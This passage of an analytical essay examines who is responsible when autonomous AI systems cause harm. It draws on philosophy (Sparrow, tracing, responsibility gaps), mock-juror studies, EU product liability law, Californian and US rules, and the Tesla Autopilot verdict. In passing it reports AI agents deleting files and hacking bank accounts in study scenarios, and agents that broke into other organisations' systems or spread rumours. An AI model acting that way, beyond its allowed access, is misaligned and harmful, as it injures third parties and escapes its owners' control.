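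Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft that, with no human controlling it, bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Sparrow looks for someone to hold responsible and rules out each candidate:

1. The programmer is not responsible, because the program does not settle what the weapon will do.
2. The commander is not responsible, because the order does not settle it either.
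3. The weapon is not responsible, because it cannot suffer, so punishing it would be senseless.
4. There is no other candidate.

Opacity and unforeseen situations support the claims about the programmer and the commander. Emergence would support them if, for example, two aircraft reacted to each other in a way that neither side's programmers had seen.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, objects that Sparrow describes his aircraft as killing deliberately and for reasons of its own. If we take that description literally, the aircraft seems as responsible as a soldier would be. Porter also notes that, according to Sparrow, whoever deploys the weapon accepts the risk that it will go wrong. It is hard to see why that person should then have no responsibility when it does.

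### Blame for taking the risk

We blame a drunk driver who hits a child, even if the driver was too drunk to control the car or notice the child, because the driver chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing, since it traces blame for the harm back to an earlier choice. If tracing is legitimate, premises 1 and 2 are false as they stand, because a person can be responsible without being able to predict or control the machine at the time of the accident.

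Ignorance can be traced in the same way. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith used the term "benighting act" for an act that wrongly leaves a person less informed. Her example is a doctor who fails to read a medical journal that warns against giving premature babies too much oxygen, then gives a baby too much and damages its eyes.

There is still some dispute about what we should blame such people for. Two hospitals might buy the same badly tested model of robot, and only one hospital's robot might injure a patient. Porter favours the view that both hospitals are equally blameworthy, but the unlucky one is to blame for more. One could also say that each is to blame only for taking the risk, but on either view someone is to blame.

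Tracing blame back to an earlier choice works only if the person should not have made that choice, given what they knew or ought to have known at the time. The driver's parents are not to blame for the crash, even though it would not have happened if they had not chosen to have a child. This requirement affects the three challenges differently.

### Opaque models that are worth using

Opacity is a poor excuse, because makers know about it when they choose the model. If the delivery robot's estimated failure rate is too high and the maker sells it anyway, we can blame the maker for that decision without understanding how the model works.

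This doesn't mean that somebody is to blame for every mistake. Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to an AI system that has a better record and classifies the tumour as benign. The system is wrong, and the patient dies because treatment comes too late.

The decision to defer might still be right. Suppose that out of every 100 malignant tumours, the radiologist misses 10 and the system misses 6, including 4 that both miss. A hospital that always follows the system will detect 6 tumours that the radiologist would have missed, and miss 2 that the radiologist would have caught. It can foresee that the system will miss some tumours the radiologist would have caught, but not in which patients. It could also order a biopsy whenever either the radiologist or the system suspects cancer. It would then miss only 4 tumours, but more patients would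 have unnecessary biopsies. If the hospital could easily have afforded those biopsies, it is open to blame for not ordering them, but if it couldn't, it may have taken a justified risk.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compare such cases to a bridge that collapses although its engineers took every reasonable precaution. Nobody is to blame, and they think this is acceptable if the risk to each person was as low as the technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because AI lacks the settled standard of reasonable care that engineers have for bridges. The standard is indeed unsettled, but a firm that sells a system before anyone knows how much testing is enough has chosen to do so, and we can ask whether it should have waited.

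Opacity seems to hide blame more often than it removes it. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, distinguish a responsibility gap from a case where someone steps in chewing gum. Whoever dropped the gum is to blame, but the person who stepped in it will never find out who that was. Likewise, engineers who carelessly used too few training pictures are at fault even if the woman in the ordinary coat can't prove that more pictures would have saved her.

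### Dangers that nobody could have known about

In *Roe v Minister of Health*, the harm can be traced back to the hospital's choice to keep its ampoules in phenol, but the hospital was not at fault for that choice because doctors did not yet know of the danger. The same excuse applies to a maker whose robot injures someone through a danger unknown to science. It does not apply to the maker of the robot that stopped on a dark kerb, because that maker could easily have found out about power cuts.

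A maker may know that its robots will meet surprises without knowing which, and may even have estimated how often they will meet a new type of situation. This knowledge is a good reason to blame a maker that omitted easy general precautions, such as a low speed limit. Someone who thinks the maker is always to blame could apply the same reasoning to one that took them all, but there it is a poor reason, since anyone who introduces a new medicine also knows that it may have effects nobody has thought of.

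Porter's account of delegation is stricter. Porter, who co-wrote *Mind the Gaps*, still accepts that people can lack both control and knowledge when an autonomous system causes harm, but denies that this leaves nobody responsible. Porter argues that people who hand a decision to a machine must answer for the result as if they had acted themselves, even if nobody could have foreseen it, because they start the task, authorise the machine and let it take their place. This applies to the user who sets the machine to work, the regulators who approve it and the engineers who decide what it may do.

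Someone may have to answer for a harm without being to blame for it. Porter thinks that people who delegate a task to an autonomous system escape blame only if they were not negligent, considered whether the risk was fairly shared, and had a purpose good enough to justify the risk. Clearing a minefield might be such a purpose. In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta takes a self-driving car to the supermarket, and it injures a child who runs out from behind parked cars in patchy sunlight. Porter considers her errand morally neutral, which is not enough to justify the risk.

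This standard seems too strict. If the car is safer than Jacinta's own driving, using it reduces the risk to children. We would not usually blame a careful driver for an unavoidable accident on the way to the supermarket, so Porter's standard would treat Jacinta more harshly for making the safer choice. Porter replies in part that being hurt by a machine is a different kind of harm, over which people have less control. But I doubt the child's parents would accept a higher risk of injury in exchange for a human driver.

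The idea that someone must answer for the harm is more persuasive than the strict standard of blame. A maker that could not have known of the danger can still owe the victim an explanation, an apology and help.

### Harms that nobody chose as a whole

Porter gives a reason to think that emergent behaviour threatens control as well as knowledge. A resident named Tom tells a care-home robot that lifts people out of their chairs what he wants in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and hurt him. This action did not follow from anyone's reasoning, whereas it would have if an engineer had misjudged how much force was safe.

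Even so, tracing works fairly well in Tom's case, because one company assembled the robot and could have tested it in a noisy room. The same is true of Uber's crash in Tempe.

Tracing responsibility is much less certain when the parts belong to unconnected firms. Each maker of the two robots that pushed a pedestrian off the pavement chose its own yielding rule, but neither chose how the two rules would combine. Those who blame the makers can argue that each knew its robot would share the pavement with others and could have asked how those robots gave way. Its ignorance would be a little like the doctor's. But if 100 firms had robots in the city, each would have to ask 99 others, and there would be 4,950 pairs of rules to compare. It would be far easier for the city to set one rule for everyone.

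If the city had no duty to do so, this looks like a real gap. Somebody ought to prevent injuries of this kind, but each firm took reasonable care with its own robot, and nobody had the job of looking at the robots together. The case differs from a responsibility void. In a void, no participant could have prevented the harm alone, whereas either firm could have prevented this injury by choosing the other's rule. Nor is it simply a case of many hands. Lauwaert and Oimann discuss the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and nobody had checked them. Several people were at fault for the capsizing, and the difficulty was deciding how much each was to blame, whereas perhaps nobody was at fault for the injury at the kerb.

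This kind of gap can be closed. Once the city makes an official responsible for how different firms' robots interact, or the firms agree on a body to test how their rules work together, there will be someone to blame for the next injury.

### Philosophers who doubt the gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that holding someone responsible takes several forms, so people who can't find anyone to blame may still be able to demand answers or insist that somebody put things right. Peter Königs is more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he asks those who believe in gaps to specify when they occur and why they would be bad, and he finds the usual answers unconvincing. Lang and colleagues count both among the gap's "deniers", though Königs mainly puts the burden of proof on those who believe in gaps.

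Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) that a harm is either blameless, so there is no one who should be blamed, or one for which designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real danger is a control gap, where a machine has too little control over its own behaviour to keep its risks morally acceptable.

The dilemma works well for opaque models. If a vision model misses too many pedestrians, its maker should not have sold it, and if it misses very few, some accidents may be nobody's fault. The dilemma works less well for the two robots. Calling the injury blameless is accurate if nobody had a duty to test them together, but it makes it seem acceptable that nobody had that duty. The idea of a control gap is more useful here, if we apply it to all the robots on the pavement together rather than to each one separately.

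### Gaps other than blame

Even if we can always find someone to blame, other gaps in responsibility may remain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci identify three besides the gap in culpability. A gap in moral accountability, the duty to explain one's actions to others, arises when a doctor can't tell a patient why an AI system made a diagnosis. A gap in public accountability can arise when a public agency relies on a private company's software and no official can explain a decision to citizens. A gap in active responsibility arises when engineers, managers or users don't realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

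Tracing may let us blame a hospital for buying a reckless system, but it doesn't explain to the patient what in the scan led to the system's output. Opacity is therefore a much better argument for a gap in explanation than for a gap in blame. The problem with the pavement robots is closer to a missing sense of active responsibility, because each firm could sincerely believe that it had no responsibility for other firms' robots.

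Lang and colleagues accept that sometimes no one is to blame, and propose that people then volunteer to take responsibility, which they call responsibilisation. A hospital and its staff would take on explaining the opaque system's recommendations and answering for past harm, while its developers would take on anticipating errors and preventing them from recurring. Anyone who refused would act wrongly, though they would not be blameworthy, because they had all chosen to build or use a system that they knew would leave no one with these duties.

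That last claim brings the proposal close to tracing. If the hospital knowingly accepted the gap, it is not obviously blameless for leaving it open. The proposal also depends on goodwill, and a company facing an expensive claim may not have much. Its best feature is that people agree on their duties before anyone is hurt, when no one yet knows who will have to pay. Lang and colleagues may be too pessimistic about correction. They think developers can't find out why an opaque model misdiagnosed a patient or explicitly teach it to avoid similar mistakes. But developers can retrain a model and measure whether it misses fewer such tumours, even if they never learn why it missed the first one.

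In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), by contrast, John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. If two patients need the only free ventilator, whoever chooses between them will have let someone die and may feel guilty for years, however good the decision. Danaher thinks handing such choices to a machine can be a worthwhile relief because it leaves nobody to blame.

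This is plausible for choices that have no right answer, but it doesn't extend to ordinary accidents, where blame gives people a reason to be careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that the more easily designers and operators can escape blame, the less effort they will put into safety. The hospital could also still be blamed for how it chose and tested the machine, and perhaps for having only one ventilator.

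### How people assign cause and blame

Psychologists have begun to test whether ordinary people find anyone to blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies in which British and American participants read a short story about someone who loses money because an AI system or a person hacks bank accounts. They rated how much each party caused the loss on a scale from 0 to 100, as well as how much each was to blame and could have foreseen it.

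The first study had 50 participants, and the others had about 160 each. The second and third varied who chose what:

| Story | Human's rating as a cause | AI's rating as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack, and it does | 82 | 62 |
| User asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI tells a person to hack, and the person does | 83 | 57 |
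| AI asks for money, and the person chooses to hack | 92 | 25 |

Ratings of blame followed the same pattern. When only one party chose the crime, participants mostly blamed that party. When one party ordered the crime and the other committed it, they blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. It made little difference whether the AI had chosen only the method or the goal as well.

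In the fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI. In one version the company ignored tests showing that the AI could attack banks, and in the other it failed to run them. When the company hadn't run the tests, participants rated it about as strong a cause as the AI. Adding the company lowered the user's ratings but barely changed the AI's. Given the responsibility gap, Carro and Lagnado find it notable that people still held developers responsible when they thought an AI had played a leading part. But the company was careless in both versions, so the study didn't test what people think when everyone has been careful.

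In the fifth study, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the user as a cause at 25 on average, compared with 51 among earlier participants who read about a single AI. The user's conduct was the same in both versions, and participants did not have to make their ratings add up to a fixed total. A defendant who used an AI system might therefore benefit from describing it to a jury as a collection of parts.

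### Mock jurors who could not blame the machine

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied what happens to blame that people want to put on an AI system. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories. In one story, criminals fake a kidnapping with a cloned voice. In another, an AI system deletes a business's files. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that supplied the AI and the AI itself.

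Of the 190 participants who passed the reading checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. They were not much more likely than the others to think that the AI systems they used could plan or feel. Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without giving any to the AI.

Three jurors had started with the same division for a story about a leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second answers were quite different:

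| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Scaled everyone up in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved fault towards the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

In 71 of the 97 answers (73%) where jurors had given the AI some fault, the victim or user ended up with a noticeably larger share. That count is generous because it includes jurors who merely scaled up everyone's share. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for scaling, the victim's or user's share still rose in 26 of 95 answers (27%). Some victims in the stories had an obvious fault, such as ignoring two emails that recommended backups, so victims in other cases might be blamed less.

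In the last part of the experiment, about two-thirds of the jurors learned a legal rule with a threshold. Under one such rule, a victim who bears half the fault or more receives nothing. Jurors could see how their percentages of fault affected the payments, but few changed those percentages enough to cross a threshold. This happened in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 from jurors who had learned only rules without thresholds. None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself, although together they shifted outcomes slightly in the victims' favour.

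The few jurors who crossed a threshold did not mention the money. One cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, exactly the threshold, by assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the story.

These experiments do not show that people perceive a responsibility gap, but their designs made such a perception hard to detect. The mock jurors had to assign all of the fault to somebody, and the developers in Carro and Lagnado's study had behaved badly. A better test would describe a maker and a user who had taken every reasonable precaution, and let participants answer that nobody was at fault. If most people still blamed the maker, that would not prove that the maker deserved it, since some of the mock jurors blamed the victim when they could no longer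 blame the AI.

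## Liability rules and the challenge each one answers

Since the 1980s, European law has held the makers of defective products strictly liable, so a court can order them to pay without finding anyone at fault. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates those rules for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Robots that reach the market earlier stay under the old rules, so courts will apply both sets of rules for years.

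### What strict liability leaves to prove

A claimant under the Directive must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. It doesn't matter how careful the maker was. The makers of the Law Commission's household robot took every reasonable precaution before it injured an infant, so they could defeat a negligence claim. They would probably still lose under the Directive, because people can fairly expect a cleaning robot not to injure infants.

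Under strict liability, a claimant need not prove carelessness but must still prove that the defect caused the injury. In negligence, the woman in the ordinary coat must show that the robot would have detected her if the maker had trained it with proper care. Under the Directive, she can say the defect is that the robot drives into pedestrians in daylight. A robot without that defect would have stopped, so causation almost follows from the description. If her lawyers instead describe the defect as a shortage of training pictures, she must again show that the robot would have detected her if it had been trained differently.

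The maker will then deny that the robot is defective. If it fails to detect one pedestrian in a million and human couriers hit people more often, the maker can argue that the public has no right to expect better. She can reply that people expect any robot to stop for someone in plain view. The Directive sets no acceptable failure rate, so courts will have to choose between these arguments.

A ruling against one robot could affect a whole fleet. In the Council of the EU's final text of the Directive, the recitals (explanatory notes before the articles) allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. Robots that run the same version of a model arguably form one series.

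### Disclosure and presumptions for opaque models

Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can get a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the recitals, the defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A maker could therefore have to produce a summary of every case in which its robots failed to detect a pedestrian, instead of millions of raw log entries.

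The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, or if the law required the product to keep logs and it had no means of doing so. Article 9 therefore deals well with secrecy and fairly well with missing records, but no court can order a maker to disclose an explanation that nobody has. The Directive also doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so a claimant has to rely on national procedure to get logs held by a company they aren't suing.

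Article 10 addresses opacity more directly. A court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes, and a robot that runs into a visible pedestrian on a clear afternoon may also qualify. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect.

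For harder cases there is Article 10(4). The court must presume a defect, causation or both if two conditions hold despite disclosure:

1. The claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the point, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity.
2. The claimant shows that the point is likely.

The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty and give the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that the difficulty exists, but doesn't have to prove it or explain how the system's characteristics cause it.

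If expert evidence puts the chance that a defect caused the woman's injury at 70%, a court that normally requires near certainty would dismiss her claim. Under Article 10(4), 70% is probably enough to raise the presumption, which the maker then has to rebut. It might do so by showing that a vandal had covered the camera. It can't easily do so by explaining how the model reached its output, because it doesn't know either. The maker now bears much of the burden of opacity, which seems fair, since it chose the model.

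A claimant who can't meet the "likely" threshold because the system is opaque still loses. In the case of the child who became dependent on a school robot, experts may be unable to estimate whether a different robot would have done less harm. The presumptions also apply only to claims under the Directive, which are against manufacturers, importers and certain other suppliers. National law still governs a claim that a shop used its robot carelessly.

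### Power cuts and the limits of science

The man who tripped over the robot in the dark has little trouble proving causation, but he has to persuade the court that a safe robot would not have stopped on an unlit kerb. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use under Article 7(2)(b). Foreseeability therefore matters even in strict liability, and lawyers may argue about how narrowly to describe a use, just as they argue about how narrowly to describe a kind of harm in negligence.

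The man would probably win, even though the maker will argue that it sold the robot only for streets with working signals. That defence is weaker here than in negligence. The recitals treat some misuse as foreseeable, such as misuse by children or by an inattentive machine operator, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A shop that sends the robot along a normal street is also using it as the maker intended, and power cuts happen on normal streets.

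The maker could also try to rely on the state-of-knowledge defence in Article 11(1)(e), which requires it to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what this particular maker knew, so the defence does not help a maker whose designers never thought about power cuts.

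For products that the maker keeps updating, the recitals refer to knowledge during the whole period of the maker's control. A danger that researchers discover in 2028 may then count against the maker of a robot sold in 2027. The maker also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was software under its control or the lack of a necessary safety update.

Makers of learned models may take the defence further and argue that nobody could have found this particular blind spot, because no scientist can read the weights. An English decision under the old rules, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), suggests that this argument would fail. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to tell which. The High Court held that the defence was unavailable once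 the risk was known. By that reasoning, a maker that knows vision models sometimes miss people can't use the defence on the ground that it couldn't predict whom they would miss. EU courts don't have to follow the decision, and its reasoning is weaker for a kind of failure that nobody has seen before.

Article 18 lets member states keep existing rules that deny makers this defence, or adopt new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies them. In other states, someone harmed by a danger that science could not yet detect has no claim under the Directive, much as the patients in *Roe* had no remedy. States may, but need not, set up compensation schemes for victims who can hold no one liable.

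### Products that interact

Article 7(2)(d) also requires a court assessing a product's safety to consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use together with it. This rule suits a smart home, where one person connects a lock to an alarm. It fits the two yielding robots less well, since neither firm's customers use the other's robot. The recitals refer more loosely to the foreseeable effects of other products, but a recital can't override an article.

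The pedestrian may not need Article 7(2)(d), because the court considers all the circumstances anyway. The public can reasonably expect a robot to stop moving towards a person, however many times it has to give way. If so, each robot is defective on its own, even though its yielding rule was sensible for everyday encounters.

Articles 12 and 13 then make the claim much simpler. Suppose the pedestrian's losses come to €60,000:

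- If both robots are defective, the makers are jointly and severally liable, so the pedestrian can recover the full €60,000 from either. Calculations of causal shares matter only when that maker asks the other to contribute.
- If only one robot is defective, its maker still owes €60,000, because what a third party did doesn't reduce its liability.
- If neither robot is defective, the pedestrian gets nothing.

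The Directive can fail to deal with emergent behaviour when every product involved was safe enough, because joint liability applies only to makers of defective products. Article 13 also allows a reduction in compensation for the injured person's own fault.

Article 11(1)(f) exempts the maker of a component if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave. If a supplier sells a distance sensor accurate to five centimetres, and a robot maker combines it with software that needs accuracy to one centimetre, the robot maker is liable and the supplier is not. This is sensible because the robot maker could have tested the two parts together. A firm that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it into service also becomes liable as its manufacturer.

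These rules work when someone assembled the parts, but they do little for a person harmed by software agents that have unrelated owners and happen to interact online, because no manufacturer combined them.

### Who can claim, and for what

Only human beings can suffer damage that the Directive compensates, though an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. Several of the losses already discussed fall outside it:

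| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian's broken leg | Yes | Personal injury |
| A family's photographs, deleted by an agent on their computer | Yes | Private data |
| PocketOS's deleted database | No | The victim is a company, and the data were for business use |
| An absurd price that a customer pays for a textbook | No | A purely financial loss |
| Investors' losses in a flash crash | No | A purely financial loss |

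Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Their rights generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A maker can't limit its liability to victims by contract.

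The exclusions mostly affect emergent behaviour. Interacting robots can injure people, but pricing programs, trading programs and office agents mainly cause financial losses or destroy business data.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a companion law in 2022 for claims based on fault. It argued that high initial costs and long proceedings could lead victims of AI to give up their claims. Under the proposal, if a claimant had proved a defendant's fault, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that this fault led to the AI system's output. That would have helped with the hardest part of a negligence claim over an opaque model. Companies could have brought claims, and operators could have been defendants. The proposal would not have helped claimants who couldn't show fault, for example when the harm came from two sensible rules interacting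 badly.

Legislators disagreed about whether the AI liability directive was needed. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that one Liberal member had heard of no case that existing law didn't cover. Axel Voss, the centre-right member in charge of the file, wanted to replace 27 national approaches with one. A study by Parliament's research service went further, urging a broader law on software and strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, according to Stieffatre's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*.

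The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and withdrew it on 6 October. In December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

The dispute returned a year later, when Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules in a plenary debate on 22 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, which sets safety duties for AI systems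 and their developers.

The phone charger comparison is odd because the new Directive already treats software much like a charger. Van Sparrentak had a better point in asking for a law that covers testing and development. The Directive exempts a maker that never placed the product on the market or put it into service. In the summer's hacking incidents, models that were unreleased or under test got into other organisations' systems, and organisations can't claim under the Directive anyway. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, says some legislators see the same gap. The AI Act lets the Commission fine developers, but the fines don't compensate victims.

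### Negligence and autonomy in the United States

American courts use both negligence and strict product liability, and the rules vary by state. The two are more alike than they sound, because in many states a claimant alleging a dangerous design must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, even under strict liability. For a learned model, that can mean training another one, so opacity remains a serious obstacle even when the claimant need not prove carelessness.

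Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers agents that go rogue. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence works when reasonable care can't remove the risk that an agent will harm third parties.

Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule was passed as AB 316 and is now the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), no defendant was known to have succeeded with that defence. Air Canada made a similar argument in British Columbia, calling its chatbot a separate legal entity, but the tribunal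 ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812.02 for the chatbot's false promise of a discount.

Business groups feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted version expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A maker therefore can't argue that the AI system acted autonomously and is to blame, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. Courts may find these two arguments hard to tell apart. The rule is useful against a defendant who claims that the machine's own output broke the chain of causation, but it otherwise doesn't address opacity, unforeseen situations or emergent behaviour.

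The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has taken a similar position. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, warned in September 2026 that the people behind "rogue" AI will answer for it (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). Two years earlier, he had objected when the agency penalised Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that the agency shouldn't punish a developer for making a general tool that others might misuse (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). The two positions are compatible if a company is responsible for what its own agent does, but not for everything a customer could do with its tool.

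It is unclear how far the FTC will act on the warning. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, wrote that the agency had cut back enforcement over what AI products do and concentrated on false claims about them. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the FTC began an inquiry into leading developers in October. A chair's statement also gives an injured person no new right to sue. It settles who can't avoid responsibility by blaming a machine, but it doesn't make an opaque model easier to investigate or show which of several interacting agents caused a loss.

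For agents that work with a user over many steps, *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes looking at how the two interacted. If the user treated the agent as a tool, ordinary rules about defects and warnings would apply. If they planned together, courts could borrow from the law on people who act in concert. Yao treats cases where the agent drifted by itself as a separate group. This sorting could help divide responsibility between a user and a developer, but a court would need to know how the plan developed, and an agent's written reasoning does not reliably show this.

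### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Autopilot requires the driver's constant attention, so it is a borderline example of an autonomous system.

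In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report on the appeal.

The parties argued largely about how Tesla should have provided for inattentive drivers. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* mentions a 2016 Tesla video whose caption claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A company that advertises like this should expect drivers to stop watching the road. The jury could therefore reach its verdict without an explanation of how the software worked internally, and the case is a poor guide to claims that depend on such an explanation. It also did not involve separate automated systems that each worked properly.

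Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the case is still pending. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that punishing Tesla made no sense when the jury had put most of the responsibility on the driver. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut them from $200 million to about $129 million.

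Tesla's $43 million was its share of a total of about $130 million, because a defendant in Florida generally pays only for its own share of the fault. Under the new EU Directive, the maker of a defective car would owe an injured bystander full compensation, however careless the driver had been, and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. The European rule is much better for a victim whose injury has several causes, though European courts seldom award punitive damages and usually award less compensation.

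### Insurers first in Britain

Britain left the EU before the new Directive and still relies on negligence and the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the old European rules. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a different approach to self-driving cars by requiring a company to be responsible for each vehicle that the government authorises to drive itself. The government must set safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives.

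Compensation comes mainly through an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then seek the money from whoever was responsible. The victim has to prove that the car caused the accident, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless.

Making the insurer pay the victim first deals with opacity better than any presumption does. If a car's vision model misses a pedestrian, she can usually prove her claim with a video of the collision. The difficult argument with the maker falls to the insurer, which has more money than she does and may have records of many similar accidents. The insurer also pays if the accident happened in a situation that nobody foresaw.

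The scheme is less useful for emergent behaviour. If a hundred cars jam the streets and delay an ambulance, the patient would first have to argue that the cars caused an "accident". The law also covers only authorised vehicles, so somebody harmed by a pavement robot or a travel agent's software would probably have to use the ordinary rules. In 2025 the government said it expected to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

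### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Every rule so far depends on finding a person or company to sue. Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed a framework for cases where that is difficult, based on medieval English animal law. They sort AI agents by how dangerous they are and by how "domesticated" they are, meaning how far a responsible party controls them. The examples come from Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) and Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*:

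| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Clear owner | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot promises a discount | Pit bull: a hospital's system ranks emergency patients |
| No clear owner | Fox: an agent spreads rumours about a programmer who rejected its code | Wolf: an agent empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock worries most about "wolves", agents that nobody controls. An agent might pass a person's job on to thousands of other agents, until nobody can connect the harm with anyone's decision. Another might keep running after its owner has forgotten it. Weinstock wants to bring such agents back under somebody's control. A bank's website, for instance, could refuse any agent that doesn't carry something identifying its owner, as a dog's collar does. Weinstock also raises the possibility of giving AI systems a legal status like a corporation's, so that people could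 sue them. That would help victims only if the system had money or insurance.

The comparison with dogs suggests that strict liability is a good way to deal with opacity. When a dog bites someone, courts don't ask what went on in its brain, and in many places the owner is strictly liable. An identifier linking each agent to its owner, like a dog's collar, would also help with emergent behaviour, because a victim could at least find the owners of the agents involved. It wouldn't establish how much of the harm each owner is responsible for or what an owner should have foreseen.

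Animal law also contains a rule that would be dangerous to apply to software. In traditional American law, the keeper of a native wild animal stops being strictly liable once it has escaped and returned to the wild. A similar rule for software would reward a company for losing control of it. Farrar comes close to the same mistake by using the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 as an example of wolves. Those agents were dangerous, but they were known to belong to OpenAI.

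### Whether liability deters useful products

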